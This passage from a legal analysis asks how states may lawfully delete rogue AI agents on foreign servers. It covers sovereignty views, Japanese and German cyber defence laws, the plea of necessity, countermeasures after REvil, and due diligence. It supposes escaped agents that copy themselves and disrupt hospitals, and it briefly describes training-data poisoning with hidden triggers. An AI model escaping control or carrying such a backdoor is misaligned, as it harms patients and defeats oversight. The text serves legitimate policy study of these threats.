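Goldsmith and Loomis, among the manual's sharpest critics, object that the experts based the government-function test on a remark in a 1928 arbitration over a Pacific island and hardly looked at what states do. But they accept the ban on enforcing the law abroad, which states have long invoked when foreign police acted on their soil. The botnet example therefore has stronger legal support than most of the commentary to Rule 4. The Dutch government is a little more cautious, writing in 2019 that using investigative powers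 across borders without permission is traditionally a breach of sovereignty, but that opinion is divided on what counts as using them across borders.

Goldsmith and Loomis read the ban as applying only to law enforcement, so a military operation that does not serve law enforcement falls outside it. Cyber Command's change to Trickbot and the police change to Emotet did much the same thing to strangers' computers, and neither broke the machines. Yet on their reading, the Emotet operation is, oddly, harder to defend under the usurpation test, because police carried it out and described it as evidence gathering.

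The distinction could encourage a government to use its military instead of its police, which would make such operations less open. In *Tallinn, Hacking, and Customary International Law* (2017), Ghappour observes that police hacking across borders is more likely to become public than military or intelligence operations. Police usually have to explain in court where their evidence came from.

Whether soldiers or police carry out an operation should not decide whether it counts as law enforcement, though. Soldiers would be enforcing the law if they collected evidence for a trial. But if police deleted an agent only to keep a hospital running, with no suspect and no planned prosecution, they could argue that they were preventing harm rather than enforcing the law. Goldsmith and Loomis define enforcement as making people comply with a state's laws or punishing them for not complying, and an agent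 is not a person who can comply or fail to comply.

The host state can reasonably reply that deciding what dangerous software to remove from computers in its territory, and how, is also a job for its own authorities. On that reading, foreign soldiers who delete the agent usurp the same function as foreign police would. The experts never agreed on a definition of "inherently governmental functions", so a state could not safely rely on having sent soldiers instead of police.

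### The British and American positions

In 2018 the British attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said that current international law had no specific rule against violating territorial sovereignty in cyberspace, a position Britain repeated in 2021 and 2022. Britain accepts that a state may not intervene in another's affairs, but intervention generally requires coercion, meaning pressure on something the other state is entitled to decide for itself. If another state deleted a rogue agent from a server in Manchester, it would probably not be coercing Britain in this sense.

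Britain's best argument is that a prohibition on states must be clearly established in a treaty or in custom. Respect for sovereignty is too general an idea to determine by itself which intrusions are illegal. Corn and Taylor, who had both worked as lawyers for the US Department of Defense, take a similar view in *Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber* (2017). They treat sovereignty as a principle that guides states, not as a separate rule that a state can break.

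Goldsmith and Loomis counted at least sixteen state cyberattacks between 2007 and 2020 that caused a loss of function, and twelve that interfered with or usurped government functions, with some attacks counted in both groups. They found no case in which the victim complained of a breach of a customary rule of sovereignty. Georgia came closest after a Russian attack in 2019, when it accused Russia of violating its sovereignty but did not say that Russia had broken international law.

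Some of that evidence is now out of date. Goldsmith and Loomis wrote in 2021 that only a few states had endorsed anything like Rule 4. Since then Canada, Denmark, Ireland, Costa Rica, Austria and the African Union have said that sovereignty is a binding rule in cyberspace. *Mapping the Position* counts 27 states with individual positions on sovereignty in cyberspace, in addition to the African Union's joint position. Britain is now nearly alone in rejecting the rule outright. But official statements are easier to make than protests, and victims' past reluctance to call an attack illegal still has some value as evidence.

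The United States has avoided saying whether sovereignty is a binding rule in its own right. It said in 2021 that remote operations on computers in another state "do not constitute a per se violation of international law", especially if they have little or no effect there. It added that some operations without consent could be unlawful even if they involve neither force nor intervention. Under this position, Glowing Symphony could still be lawful.

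### One copy on a working server

Suppose Japanese officials get the password to a rented server abroad, stop the agent and delete its weights. The server stays on, and the hosting company's other customers notice nothing. The host state has not consented. On the main views, the result would be roughly this:

| View | If soldiers delete the copy | If police delete the copy |
|---|---|---|
| African Union | Breach | Breach |
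| France | Probably a breach | Probably a breach |
| *Tallinn Manual* | Disputed, since nothing else stops working | Breach if it is law enforcement |
| Canada | Probably no breach | Probably no breach |
| New Zealand | No breach if necessary and minimally destructive | Unclear |
| United Kingdom | No breach unless it is coercive | Probably the same |
| United States | No automatic breach | Traditionally requires consent |

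Canada takes the unusual position that when its police act remotely from Canadian territory, with negligible effects in another state, they are not exercising enforcement power in the other state. The British statements do not distinguish police from soldiers, but Britain made them mainly with hostile operations between states in mind, so reading them as permission for police searches would be risky.

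The table applies only if the deletion goes well. If the officials had to exploit a flaw and the server crashed, taking a clinic's records offline, nearly every state that accepts a rule of sovereignty would see a possible breach. Canada counts unintended effects as well as intended ones. It also says that a series of small operations can add up to a breach, so deleting 10,000 copies from home computers in Germany might be a breach even if deleting one would not be.

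The server's other uses also matter. On a rented machine that runs only the agent, deleting the agent leaves an empty but working computer. If the agent is on a tax office's machine, foreign officials who delete the wrong files may interfere with a government function even though the computer still runs. And if they have to wipe the whole disk, Canada's view on reinstalling operating systems supports them, but Costa Rica's does not.

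These positions are competing claims about one customary rule, not separate rules that each state may choose for itself, and no international court has decided between them for cyber operations. In practice, the host state's position is a fair guide to whether it will protest. If Japan deleted a copy of the agent in Britain, it could answer a British complaint by quoting the British attorney general. Kenya could cite the African Union's statement if Japan did the same on Kenyan territory.

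An operation that is lawful under international law may still be a crime under the host state's law. The State Department's legal adviser warned in 2016 that officials involved in operations abroad could face prosecution in the host country. The officials who deleted the agent in Britain might have broken the Computer Misuse Act without breaching any rule of sovereignty.

At least in the African Union's view, only states owe a duty to respect sovereignty, so a rogue AI agent does not breach it by breaking into a computer. The victim state can treat the break-in as another state's breach only if that state is responsible for the agent. But an official who deletes the agent acts for a state, so deleting it from a server in another country may violate that country's sovereignty.

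### Kurosaki's case for the strict view

Kurosaki, a Japanese professor of international law who chairs a study group for his country's defence ministry, argues in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) that AI is pushing customary law towards the strict view. In his account, governments choose the threshold for a violation by weighing the protection a low one gives their own networks from foreign intruders against the freedom a high one gives their spies and soldiers to enter networks abroad. Britain and the United States have preferred a high threshold.

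AI makes legal protection against intrusions more valuable. A foreign state that copies the weights of an American model gains the model's abilities without damaging or disrupting the developer's computers, so the territorial test in Rule 4 may not cover the theft. Britain's rule against intervention doesn't cover it either, because copying a file does not force a government to change its policy.

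Poisoned training data is similar. An attacker alters some of the data a model learns from, so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. Kurosaki cites research showing that someone could have poisoned parts of major datasets for as little as $60. The damage may not show for months or years, and by then its source may be impossible to prove. Under the strict view, the breach occurs as soon as the intruder gains access, so the victim does not have to wait for harm.

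Without a breach, a state can lawfully respond with measures such as sanctions or expelling diplomats, but it cannot take countermeasures. Kurosaki therefore sees a contradiction between American legal policy and American AI policy. The Biden administration put export controls on advanced model weights because it considered the weights important to national security, and an executive order of June 2026 directed agencies to prioritize defending AI systems. He says Washington cannot put off choosing a view much longer, though he does not say it must choose the strict one.

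Kurosaki also answers the argument from practice. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that a state that breaks a rule confirms it, rather than weakening it, if the state defends itself by appealing to an exception within the rule. Kurosaki infers that a rule also survives when the offender denies the act. China denied stealing personnel records from the American government, and Russia denied the SolarWinds intrusion, so neither claimed a right to do such things. This is a fair answer for secret operations, but it works less well for the United States, which openly announced its defend-forward policy and maintains that it is lawful.

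### Why states may keep their freedom to intrude

Kurosaki's evidence mostly shows that states want protection, which is different from accepting a legal rule. Export controls and executive orders are domestic policy, and he concedes that domestic legislation does not in itself show what a state accepts as international law. The Trump administration also withdrew the export rule on model weights in May 2025. The United States had a strong reason to change its view in 2015, when intruders took the background-check records of more than 21 million people, but it did not change it. Kurosaki answers that those records were only information about American capabilities, whereas weights are the capability itself. That is a real difference, but governments have also tolerated the theft of weapon designs.

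Lawyers disagree about how much AI changes. *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (Lieber Institute, 2026) describes a November 2025 workshop where some participants thought existing law was generally sufficient, because AI makes cyber operations larger and harder to detect but doesn't create a new kind of operation. Others thought that AI's speed and scale might overwhelm states' defences. The workshop dealt mainly with the law of war, so it is only weak evidence against Kurosaki, who himself says that AI widens an old gap rather than opening a new one.

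Rogue agents give states a reason to resist the strict view. Suppose a foreign intelligence service steals an American model and copies of it start running unsupervised on servers in three countries. The strict view would make the theft unlawful, which is what Kurosaki wants. But it would also bar the United States from entering those servers to delete the copies without consent or a valid legal excuse. And because the rule binds only states, it would not protect the developer if a criminal stole the weights or the agent copied itself out.

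A government that fears losing control of its own models may therefore want more freedom to act abroad. Japan, which Kurosaki places in the middle group, already relies on that group's higher threshold for a sovereignty violation to justify its new powers to neutralise foreign servers.

Recent national statements do not all support his view either. Austria's 2024 paper suggests that even industrial espionage may breach sovereignty, which is close to the strict view. The Czech Republic's paper of the same year states that a breach requires more than negligible effects. The African Union's statement is the strongest evidence for a shift because it represents so many states, but Kurosaki acknowledges that a majority vote does not make customary law.

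States can now argue about this in a permanent United Nations body, the Global Mechanism, which began work in 2026. The United States opposed giving it a separate group on international law. The centre in Tallinn launched a five-year project in 2021 to revise its manual. The 2017 edition complained that governments had said very little in public about the law, but the experts revising it have dozens of official statements to reconcile.

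## Japanese and German legislation on disabling servers, and the plea of necessity

Japan in 2025 and Germany in 2026 passed laws that let officials enter a hostile computer over the network and disable it, even if it is in another country. The laws establish who may order this under domestic law, but they do not replace the consent of the state where the computer is. Both governments therefore still need a legal basis in international law for acting abroad, and Japan's government has named the plea of necessity as one.

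### Japan's active cyber defence law

Japan's parliament passed the law on 16 May 2025. Until then the authorities had mostly relied on firewalls and antivirus software in the networks under attack. The law lets the police and the Self-Defence Forces, Japan's military, act against the computers that attacks come from. *New Legislation Signals Japan’s Shift to “Active” Cyber Defense* gives examples of what they might do: remove malware, disable the relay servers that attackers hide behind, or flood a server with requests until it stops working.

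In Japan, the police normally act first. Specially appointed officers may act when they find a computer that is being used, or seems to be, for an attack. The matter must be urgent, and serious harm to life, health or property must be likely if nobody intervenes. The officers can tell the computer's administrator to fix the problem or fix it themselves. Only officers of the National Police Agency may do this unless there is good reason to think the computer is in Japan.

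The prime minister can bring in the Self-Defence Forces for particularly sophisticated attacks on important systems, such as those of the government or a power company. That provision covers highly organised and planned acts by someone outside Japan. It fits a rogue agent badly, because perhaps nobody planned the attack. The police provision fits better, because it depends on the computer and the danger.

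An independent commission must approve each operation beforehand, as The Record's *Japan enacts new Active Cyberdefense Law allowing for offensive cyber operations* reports. If there is no time to ask, the officers may act first and notify the commission afterwards. They must also consult the foreign minister before they touch a computer that may be abroad, which gives the government a chance to check whether the operation complies with international law. The duty to consult does not give the minister a veto, though the police would be unlikely to go ahead if the minister objected.

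The law takes effect in stages. Adam Dobell and Grace O'Neill of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy expected the power to disable servers to start within a year and a half, by about November 2026, and the monitoring of foreign internet traffic to take up to a year longer. The police may therefore be able to disable servers before the monitoring that should help find them begins.

Speed may also be a problem. Ichida (2026) points out in *The Reality of Japan's Active Cyber Defense* that breaking into an attacker's system takes long preparation, and that governments without settled legal criteria tend to do nothing. A fast-moving agent leaves little time to prepare or to debate the law.

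Japan justifies minor operations on the view that they do not breach the other state's sovereignty. The government told parliament that necessity may excuse operations that do.

### Germany's law of November 2026

As written, Germany's law is broader than Japan's, and the German government has said much less about international law. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, passed it on 12 November 2026 with the votes of the governing parties, the CDU/CSU and the SPD, according to *Bundestag beschließt Cybersicherheitsgesetz* (2026). The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, then approved it, as dpa-AFX's *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu* (2026) reports. Under the bill, the law takes effect the day after its official publication.

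The government's reasons are in the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), the bill it sent to the Bundestag in June. As introduced, the bill gives the BKA, which ran the Emotet clean-up, three main powers against a computer attack:

- It may forbid anyone to operate a system that the danger comes from. The order would usually go to a hosting company.
- It may block, restrict or redirect the dangerous traffic, and record what it redirects.
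- It may read, delete or change data connected with the attack, if necessary by breaking into the system and without the owner's knowledge.

A company that ignores an order to shut down a system or redirect traffic can be fined up to €500,000. According to the German government, police could previously only ask providers to switch off attackers' servers, and providers regularly did nothing when they had no legal duty to act. The government expects the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) to forbid the operation of a system about 300 times a year.

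The police need a court order for these measures only if they enter a *private* computer without consent in a way that lets them collect data. A private computer is one that somebody uses personally and that could reveal a good deal about their life. In that case, the danger must also be urgent and threaten something important, such as a person's life or many people's computers. In an emergency a senior BKA official can give the order, but it lapses after three days unless a court confirms it. A rented server that runs only an agent is not private, so the BKA could delete the agent without a court order. It would need an order or the family's permission to delete an agent from a family's laptop.

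Two details of the bill make it well suited to dealing with rogue agents, although nobody seems to have drafted them with agents in mind. The bill would let police delete data including malware and "other" tools of attack. This would probably cover an agent's weights while it is attacking, but not an identical copy that the laptop's owner had downloaded for her own use. The bill also defines the danger by a list of hacking offences, but in explaining the Federal Police's matching powers, the government counts an attack as soon as the *objective* elements of an offence are present, so officers do not have to show that any human meant to break in.

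### What the German government wrote about systems abroad

The bill expressly covers action abroad. One of the BKA's new tasks is to deal with attacks where the response could affect Germany's standing among other states. The German government says it mainly has in mind measures that officers carry out from Germany on systems in other countries, such as changing or deleting data on an attacker's computer. It gives this task to a federal agency because only the federal government can weigh the consequences for foreign and security policy.

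That explanation treats entering a foreign server as a question of diplomacy. The bill's very short passage on international law states that the bill is compatible with European Union law and Germany's treaties, and specifically mentions the European Convention on Human Rights. But it does not mention customary law, which is the main source of the rule against exercising state power in another country.

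Another task covers joint operations with foreign authorities against serious attacks. The government rightly observes that shutting down a botnet in one country achieves little if machines elsewhere take over the work, so several states have to act at the same time. Each participating state can consent to what happens on its own territory, but that consent does not cover a server in a state that has not joined.

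A German judge's order does not make entering a computer abroad lawful under international law. As the bill is worded, a court in Wiesbaden, where the BKA has its seat, could approve entry into a home computer in Peru, but a German court has no more authority in Peru than the German police do. Under the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, whether an act breaches international law depends on international law alone, even if the state's own law permits or requires the act.

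A statute like Japan's or Germany's therefore gives the officer a lawful order, a budget and a defence against accusations of hacking in her own country's courts. It does not protect her from prosecution in Kenya if she deletes files on a server in Nairobi, nor does it give her government a legal answer to a Kenyan protest. Germany's constitution ranks the general rules of international law above ordinary statutes, so a German court might even interpret the new powers as ending at the border unless the other state consents or international law provides an excuse.

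The laws count as state practice, which helps to form customary law, but they do not clearly support a right to delete. By pleading necessity, Japan implies that some of its operations would be unlawful without an excuse, which tends to confirm the rule against such operations.

### Necessity under Article 25

Under Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility, a state may not rely on necessity unless it meets all of these conditions.

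1. The act protects an essential interest of the state.
2. A grave and imminent peril threatens that interest.
3. The act is the only way to protect it.
4. The act does not seriously impair an essential interest of the state it affects, or of the international community as a whole.
5. The state has not contributed to the situation.

A treaty can also rule out the plea of necessity, and the plea cannot excuse a breach of the most basic rules of international law, such as the ban on aggression.

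A state can plead necessity even if the other state has done nothing wrong, whereas countermeasures must respond to another state's breach. The plea therefore suits cases where no state controls the agent. The International Law Commission's commentary gives the example of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in March 1967 and leaked a huge amount of oil. After other attempts to limit the damage failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. Liberia had not attacked Britain, and no state protested. The comparison is imperfect because the wreck lay on the high seas, so Britain did not have to enter another state's territory, whereas police deleting an agent abroad usually would.

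### The Danube dams

The leading judgment on necessity concerns a system of dams and locks on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros, which Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build in 1977. Hungary stopped work on its part in 1989 because it feared damage to the environment and to Budapest's drinking water, among other things. It later pleaded necessity.

The International Court of Justice ruled against Hungary on this point in 1997. It accepted that necessity is part of customary law, but only "on an exceptional basis", and held that the state pleading it is not the sole judge of whether the conditions are met. It readily agreed that a state's natural environment can be an essential interest. Hungary failed on almost everything else:

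- The dangers were too uncertain. A peril has to be more than possible, although a distant one can count as imminent if it is already certain and inevitable.
- Hungary had other options. It could have treated the river water, for example, even though this would have cost more.
- Hungary had helped to bring the situation about, since it had signed the treaty knowing about the project's likely effects.

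The *Tallinn Manual* applies the same plea to computers in Rule 26. Its experts agreed that a state may act even if the attacker is not a state or is unknown. They also stressed that the plea is exceptional. Inconvenience or minor disruption is never enough, and calling a system "critical infrastructure" does not by itself make it an essential interest.

### Hospitals and the imminence of the harm

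Suppose an agent is disrupting hospitals in Osaka from a server abroad, and Japanese police want to enter the server and delete it.

Japan would easily satisfy the first condition. Germany said in its 2021 paper on international law in cyberspace that protecting citizens from serious physical harm is an essential interest of every state, whether or not the attack hits critical infrastructure, and few governments would dispute that.

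Whether the peril is grave and imminent depends on what the agent is doing. If hospitals are already turning ambulances away because their systems are down, it is both. If a copy of the agent has been found on a foreign server but has attacked nobody, the peril is only possible, which is not enough under the judgment on the Danube dams. An intermediate case is a copy that has got into a hospital's network and could shut it down at any moment. The *Tallinn Manual* would help Japan here, because it treats a peril as imminent when the last chance to prevent it is about to pass. But Japan would need evidence that the agent was likely to attack, which is hard to get for software that may change its plans without anyone knowing why.

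Japanese law is less strict than Article 25 on this point. The Record reports that the law lets police neutralise a hostile server before any malicious activity has taken place. Such an operation could have no excuse under international law even if it was legal in Japan.

Japan would also have to show that acting against the particular server would help prevent the harm. If fifty copies are attacking the hospitals and Japan deletes one, the hospitals are no safer, and the deletion is hard to describe as protecting them. Japan would have a stronger case if that copy directed the others. If Japan had to remove all fifty, it would need to satisfy the conditions separately with respect to each state where a copy was running.

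### When deletion is the only way

The plea will most often fail on the third condition. The International Law Commission's commentary excludes necessity if the state has another lawful option, including cooperation with other states, even if that option is more expensive or less convenient. Japan therefore cannot plead necessity if a cloud company would switch the server off when asked. If the server is in Frankfurt, Japan can ask Germany, whose police can now order the hosting company to shut it down. The new German law thus makes it harder for other states to plead necessity for entering a server in Germany.

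Protective steps at home also matter, since the hospitals may be able to block the traffic, disconnect the affected machines or restore their data from backups. Japan could answer that disconnecting a hospital during an emergency may itself cause deaths.

No court has decided how long a state must wait for a reply. It seems reasonable to count an alternative only if it could work before the harm occurs. Japan's plea of necessity would be fairly strong if it had called the hosting company and the host state's round-the-clock contact point on Friday evening, and nobody had answered by early the next morning while patients were being turned away. The plea would be weak if Japan had only sent one email an hour before breaking in. An agent's speed helps Japan show urgency but also weakens the case for deleting it, since the agent may already have copied itself to a server in another country.

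This condition also limits what the officers may do once they are inside, because necessity covers only what is strictly necessary to remove the danger. Stopping the agent and deleting its weights could qualify, and so might reading its files to find the copies that are attacking the hospitals. Copying the whole disk as evidence for a later trial would not qualify, because a trial does not protect the patients. The police might therefore have no excuse for the investigation they would normally carry out before deleting the agent.

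### Harm to the host state

The fourth condition compares the acting state's interest with the host state's. If the acting state disables a rented server that runs only the agent, the host state loses almost nothing except control over who acts on its territory. That loss is real, but if it always counted as serious damage to an essential interest, necessity could never excuse an intrusion.

The balance changes if the same machine holds a clinic's patient records or controls a water pump. Japan may not shut down another state's hospitals to save its own. It would also have to choose its method carefully. Flooding the server with requests, one of the options under Japanese law, could take other customers of the same hosting company offline, while logging in and deleting the agent might affect nobody else. The German bill requires some of this care. As far as technically possible, police must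 limit themselves to data connected with the attack and reverse their changes afterwards, unless that would restore the danger.

A state that successfully pleads necessity may still owe compensation. Article 27 leaves open whether it must compensate others for material loss, and Hungary accepted before the Court that necessity would not have freed it from compensating its partner. If Japanese police crashed a Kenyan company's server, Japan might have to compensate the company for its losses even though the operation was excused. The excuse also lasts only as long as the emergency, so officers could not leave a program on the server for three months in case the agent came back.

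### A state that helped to create the danger

A victim state would usually meet the last condition, that it did not contribute to the situation of necessity. Some of the hospitals in Osaka may have been running outdated software, but under the commentary a contribution rules out the plea only if it is "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral".

The home state would find it harder to plead necessity. If an American company built the agent and lost its weights, other states could argue that the United States contributed by failing to regulate the company. The judgment on the Danube dams supports this argument to some extent, because it took Hungary's omissions into account as well as its acts. Argentina pleaded necessity after its economic collapse of 2001. In 2005, the tribunal hearing a claim by the American company CMS rejected the plea, partly because the government's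 own policies had contributed substantially to the crisis. A year later, in a claim by the company LG&E, another tribunal accepted the plea for about seventeen months of the same crisis. Lawyers can therefore reasonably disagree about how much a state's policies must contribute to a crisis before it loses the plea.

A state probably does not contribute substantially just because the developer has its office there. It would if its officials knew that the weights were badly protected and did nothing, or if the government had built the agent itself. A strict reading would be awkward because it would deny the plea of necessity to the state that let the agent be built, which may also know most about how to stop it. That state could still share what it knows with the victim state, or ask the host state for permission to act.

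### Which states accept the plea

Several governments have said that necessity can apply in cyberspace:

- France wrote in 2019 that it does not rule out the plea for an attack that falls below the level of an armed attack but puts a vital interest in grave and imminent danger.
- The Netherlands, in the same year, gave the examples of an attack that makes almost the whole internet inaccessible and one that causes severe shocks to the financial markets. It does not require physical damage.
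- Germany accepted the plea in its 2021 paper, under narrow conditions, and considers that large-scale loss of function can be a grave peril even if nobody is injured.
- Japan accepted it in 2021 as well, four years before its new law.

A hospital attack that endangered patients could meet the French and German descriptions. The Dutch examples suggest a higher threshold, though they are only examples. These four governments are a small fraction of the world's states, and many national papers on cyber operations do not mention necessity. Because the plea is part of general international law, a state that has never mentioned it has not rejected it, but that state's reaction is harder to predict.

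### The fear of abuse

States have good historical reasons to distrust the plea of necessity. When German troops entered Luxembourg and Belgium in August 1914, Germany's chancellor told parliament that "necessity knows no law". Article 25's drafters knew this history, which is partly why they worded the article as a prohibition with exceptions.

The temptation to abuse the plea of necessity is greater online because an intrusion takes few resources and is often secret. A government could describe an exiled newspaper's server as a grave peril to public order and delete the newspaper's archive. Article 25 would not excuse that, but the government itself would decide whether it met the article's conditions, and a court might review the case years later or never. Japan's commission is a useful check on the police, but it is a Japanese body and decides without hearing the host state.

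Another risk is that states will come to plead necessity routinely, although the plea is meant for exceptional cases. Germany's government expects the BKA to spend about 112,000 working hours a year on reading, deleting and changing data, the equivalent of 70 full-time staff. Much of that work will presumably concern computers in Germany or operations that other states have joined. But if rogue agents become common and police enter foreign servers every week, citing an exceptional emergency each time, other governments will have reason to doubt the claim.

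## What a victim state may do when the host state does not act

If a host state ignores requests for help and the continuing harm does not meet the requirements for a plea of necessity, the victim state has two other possible grounds for acting alone. Countermeasures respond to another state's breach of international law, and self-defence responds to an armed attack. The United States came close to needing one of these grounds in 2021, when it told Russia to stop the ransomware gang REvil and threatened to act if Russia did not.

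### The campaign against REvil

REvil locked its victims' files and demanded payment for the key. In mid-2021 it hit JBS, a large meatpacking company. On 2 July it attacked Kaseya, an American firm whose software other companies use to manage their customers' computers, and the ransomware spread to those customers. According to The Moscow Times (2021), it reached about 1,500 businesses in at least 17 countries, including a Swedish supermarket chain and dozens of kindergartens in New Zealand.

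On 9 July 2021 President Biden called President Putin and repeated the demand he had made in Geneva in June that Russia disrupt the ransomware groups on its territory. Biden answered "Yes" when a reporter asked him that day whether it made sense to attack the servers themselves. Michael Schmitt, the law professor who edited the *Tallinn Manual*, quotes the exchange in *Three International Law Rules for Responding Effectively to Hostile Cyber Operations* (Just Security, 2021).

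REvil's websites disappeared a few days later. *REvil Is Down—For Now* (Alperovitch and Ward, 2021) explains that the gang took them down itself after its spokesman vanished, because it feared that police were involved. By then an allied intelligence agency had secretly broken into REvil's servers and copied the key that could unlock the files of Kaseya's customers. The FBI withheld the key for weeks while it pursued the gang.

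REvil returned in September. The foreign agency had also copied the private keys to the gang's Tor site, where REvil named its victims to pressure them. In October, U.S. Cyber Command used the keys to put up a second site at the same address, and visitors could no longer reach the original. REvil's leaders then searched their servers, found traces of the earlier break-in and shut down for fear of arrest. *Governments turn tables on ransomware gang REvil by pushing it offline* (2021), a Reuters story published by Arab News, adds that when the gang restored its sites from a backup, it restarted systems that police already controlled.

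Three months later, on 14 January 2022, Russia's FSB announced raids on 14 suspected members of REvil and said it had acted at the request of the United States. Russian courts have since convicted eight people, mainly for offences involving stolen payment card data rather than for the attacks on JBS and Kaseya.

### The missing legal ground

The United States did not publicly cite a basis in international law for the October operation. The FBI declined to comment, and the White House mentioned only disrupting ransomware groups and holding countries that shelter them accountable. Tom Kellermann, an adviser to the US Secret Service, told Reuters that the Justice Department could legally get help from the military and intelligence agencies because it had decided to treat ransomware like terrorism. His account explains which American agencies could take part, but not what they could lawfully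 do to a server abroad.

If Alperovitch and Ward are right about the method, Cyber Command may not have needed a justification. It could have run the duplicate site on its own machines without changing anything on the gang's. Copying the keys required a break-in, but Schmitt notes wide agreement that spying does not in itself breach another state's sovereignty. CFR's *Targeting of REvil* (2021), an entry in a database of cyber operations, classifies the operation as data destruction, which would be harder to justify.

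The published accounts also leave out where the servers were. If they were in Russia, the United States could have argued that Russia had failed to act, but Russia's inaction would have given the United States no right to enter servers in a third country that nobody had asked for help.

### Why the agent's own acts are not enough

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, such as disabling a server in another country, that a state takes to make another state stop a breach. Only a breach by a state permits countermeasures, so the victim state has to connect the harm to a state.

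A victim state can easily act if a government deployed the agent. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) explains that the conduct of a state's own organs, such as its army, counts as the state's conduct even if software carried out the individual action. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, argues that such a state is also responsible for harm it could reasonably have foreseen, even if it did not intend that harm.

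The test for attributing a private group's conduct to a state is much stricter. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that the United States was not responsible for everything the Nicaraguan contras did, although it had financed and equipped them and helped to plan their operations. To be responsible, the United States would have needed "effective control" of the particular operations. A state can also adopt a group's conduct as its own, but praise is probably not enough. CCDCOE's *Scenario 14* describes a government whose state media applaud a ransomware attack on foreign hospitals, and concludes that the attack is unlikely to be attributable to that government.

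Biden did not accuse Russia of directing REvil. A rogue agent is even further from state control, since it may have no operator for a government to instruct. It might have started as a government project, or a spy agency might have stolen its weights, but investigators may be unable to tell. RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants advised the American president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, identified working out who was responsible as a key need. A state that takes countermeasures against the wrong government itself breaches international law.

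In most cases, then, the victim state has to rely on the host state's own wrongdoing, because the agent's attack is not itself a breach by any state. The host state may have broken its duty by knowingly letting the agent run.

### Due diligence since the Corfu Channel case

According to the International Court of Justice, a state may not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate another state's rights. This duty is known as due diligence. The Court applied it in 1949 to a case from October 1946, when two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel and more than forty sailors died. The Court never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania watched the channel so closely that it must have known about them, and it had warned nobody.

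Rules 6 and 7 of the *Tallinn Manual* apply this to computers. As CCDCOE's *Due diligence* sets out the test, a host state breaches its duty only if all of these are true:

1. Someone carries out a harmful operation from or through its territory, or from computers its government controls.
2. The operation would be unlawful if the host state itself had carried it out.
3. The operation has serious adverse consequences for the victim state.
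4. The host state knows about it or should know.
5. The host state fails to take the measures that are feasible for it.

An agent that shuts down hospitals would meet the second and third conditions on most views that accept sovereignty as a binding rule. An agent that only copies files might not, because the host state could lawfully spy in the same way. Costa Rica partly closes this gap by recognising a separate duty to prevent significant cross-border harm, even if the activity that causes it is lawful.

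The host state does not have to monitor every computer on its territory, so the victim state usually has to tell it about the agent. A useful notice would give the server's address, the times of the attacks and enough evidence for local police to act. Norway considers that a state is more likely to be at fault for missing well-known, easily detected malware than for missing something new. An agent that rewrites its own tools would often count as new. But once Japan has sent Kenya the address of a server running the agent, Kenya can hardly claim not to know about it.

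What a state can feasibly do depends on the machine and the country. Almost any government can telephone a hosting company, but a small police force may be unable to clean thousands of hijacked home computers. The African Union measures the duty by each state's capacity, and a state that makes a reasonable effort but fails has not broken it. Austria expects every state to maintain some minimum capacity and at least to inform the victim. Estonia also counts a state's *legal* capacities, which could excuse a government whose police have no power to order a shutdown. This is hard to reconcile with the general rule that a state may not use gaps in its own law to justify breaking international law.

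The Dutch position fits rogue agents best. The Netherlands says it may ask another country to shut down servers used in an attack, wherever the attacker is and whether or not a state is behind the attack. Japan's position is narrower. Its clearest example of a host state's duty to act concerns hackers supported by that state, though Japan presents this as a minimum. Japan would probably want to read the duty more broadly if its own hospitals were attacked.

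### States that doubt the duty

More than a dozen states, including France, Germany, Japan and Kenya's representatives in the African Union, accept due diligence as a binding duty in cyberspace. Several others doubt or deny it:

- Israel said in 2020 that the concept had not become a binding rule for cyber operations. Argentina took the same view that year.
- The United Kingdom found in 2021 that there was not enough state practice to establish a specific rule.
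- The United States also said in 2021 that it had not found the necessary practice, but added that a state notified of harmful activity "must take reasonable steps to address" it.
- Canada describes due diligence as something other states expect, and is still studying whether it is law.
- New Zealand was "not yet convinced" in 2020. It issued a new position in 2025, as CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* (2025) reports.

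The American position made it hard for Biden to say that Russia was breaking the law by failing to act against REvil. Schmitt urged his government to accept both due diligence and a binding rule of sovereignty, so that it could lawfully respond to groups that no state controls. Just Security's *International Law's Role in Combating Ransomware?* (2021), by the former Cyber Command lawyer Gary Corn, replied that this would restrict the United States for little benefit. Corn argued that if sovereignty were not a binding rule, the United States could enter many servers abroad without a legal excuse. He also warned that criminals would move their servers to states too weak to stop them, since those states would not be in breach.

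Scholars are similarly divided. Kenny (2023) argues that duties of diligence belong to particular rules, such as those on the environment, and that no general duty automatically covers cyberspace. Coco and de Souza Dias (2021), in *‘Cyber Due Diligence’*, think the argument over a special cyber rule matters less because a patchwork of older duties to protect others already applies online. Jensen and Watts warn in *A Cyber Duty of Due Diligence* that applying the duty aggressively could make relations between states less stable, because more states would be in breach more often and more states could take countermeasures against them.

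### Due diligence applied to AI agents

Recent work extends the duty to AI, although this dispute is unresolved. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, says that international law arguably requires states to take care when they let companies develop or deploy agents on their territory. This would cover harm from malfunction as well as misuse, even if nobody meant the agent to attack. The paper also notes that states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm, and harm from an unpredictable agent may not be foreseeable. That objection is strong for the home state before an agent escapes, but weak for a host state that has received three messages about a server and done nothing.

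*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) instead bases its argument on the duty to protect life in human rights law. European judges have applied that duty to natural disasters, so the article argues that it also covers an AI system beyond human control. It relies on an opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights to extend the duty to people harmed in other countries.

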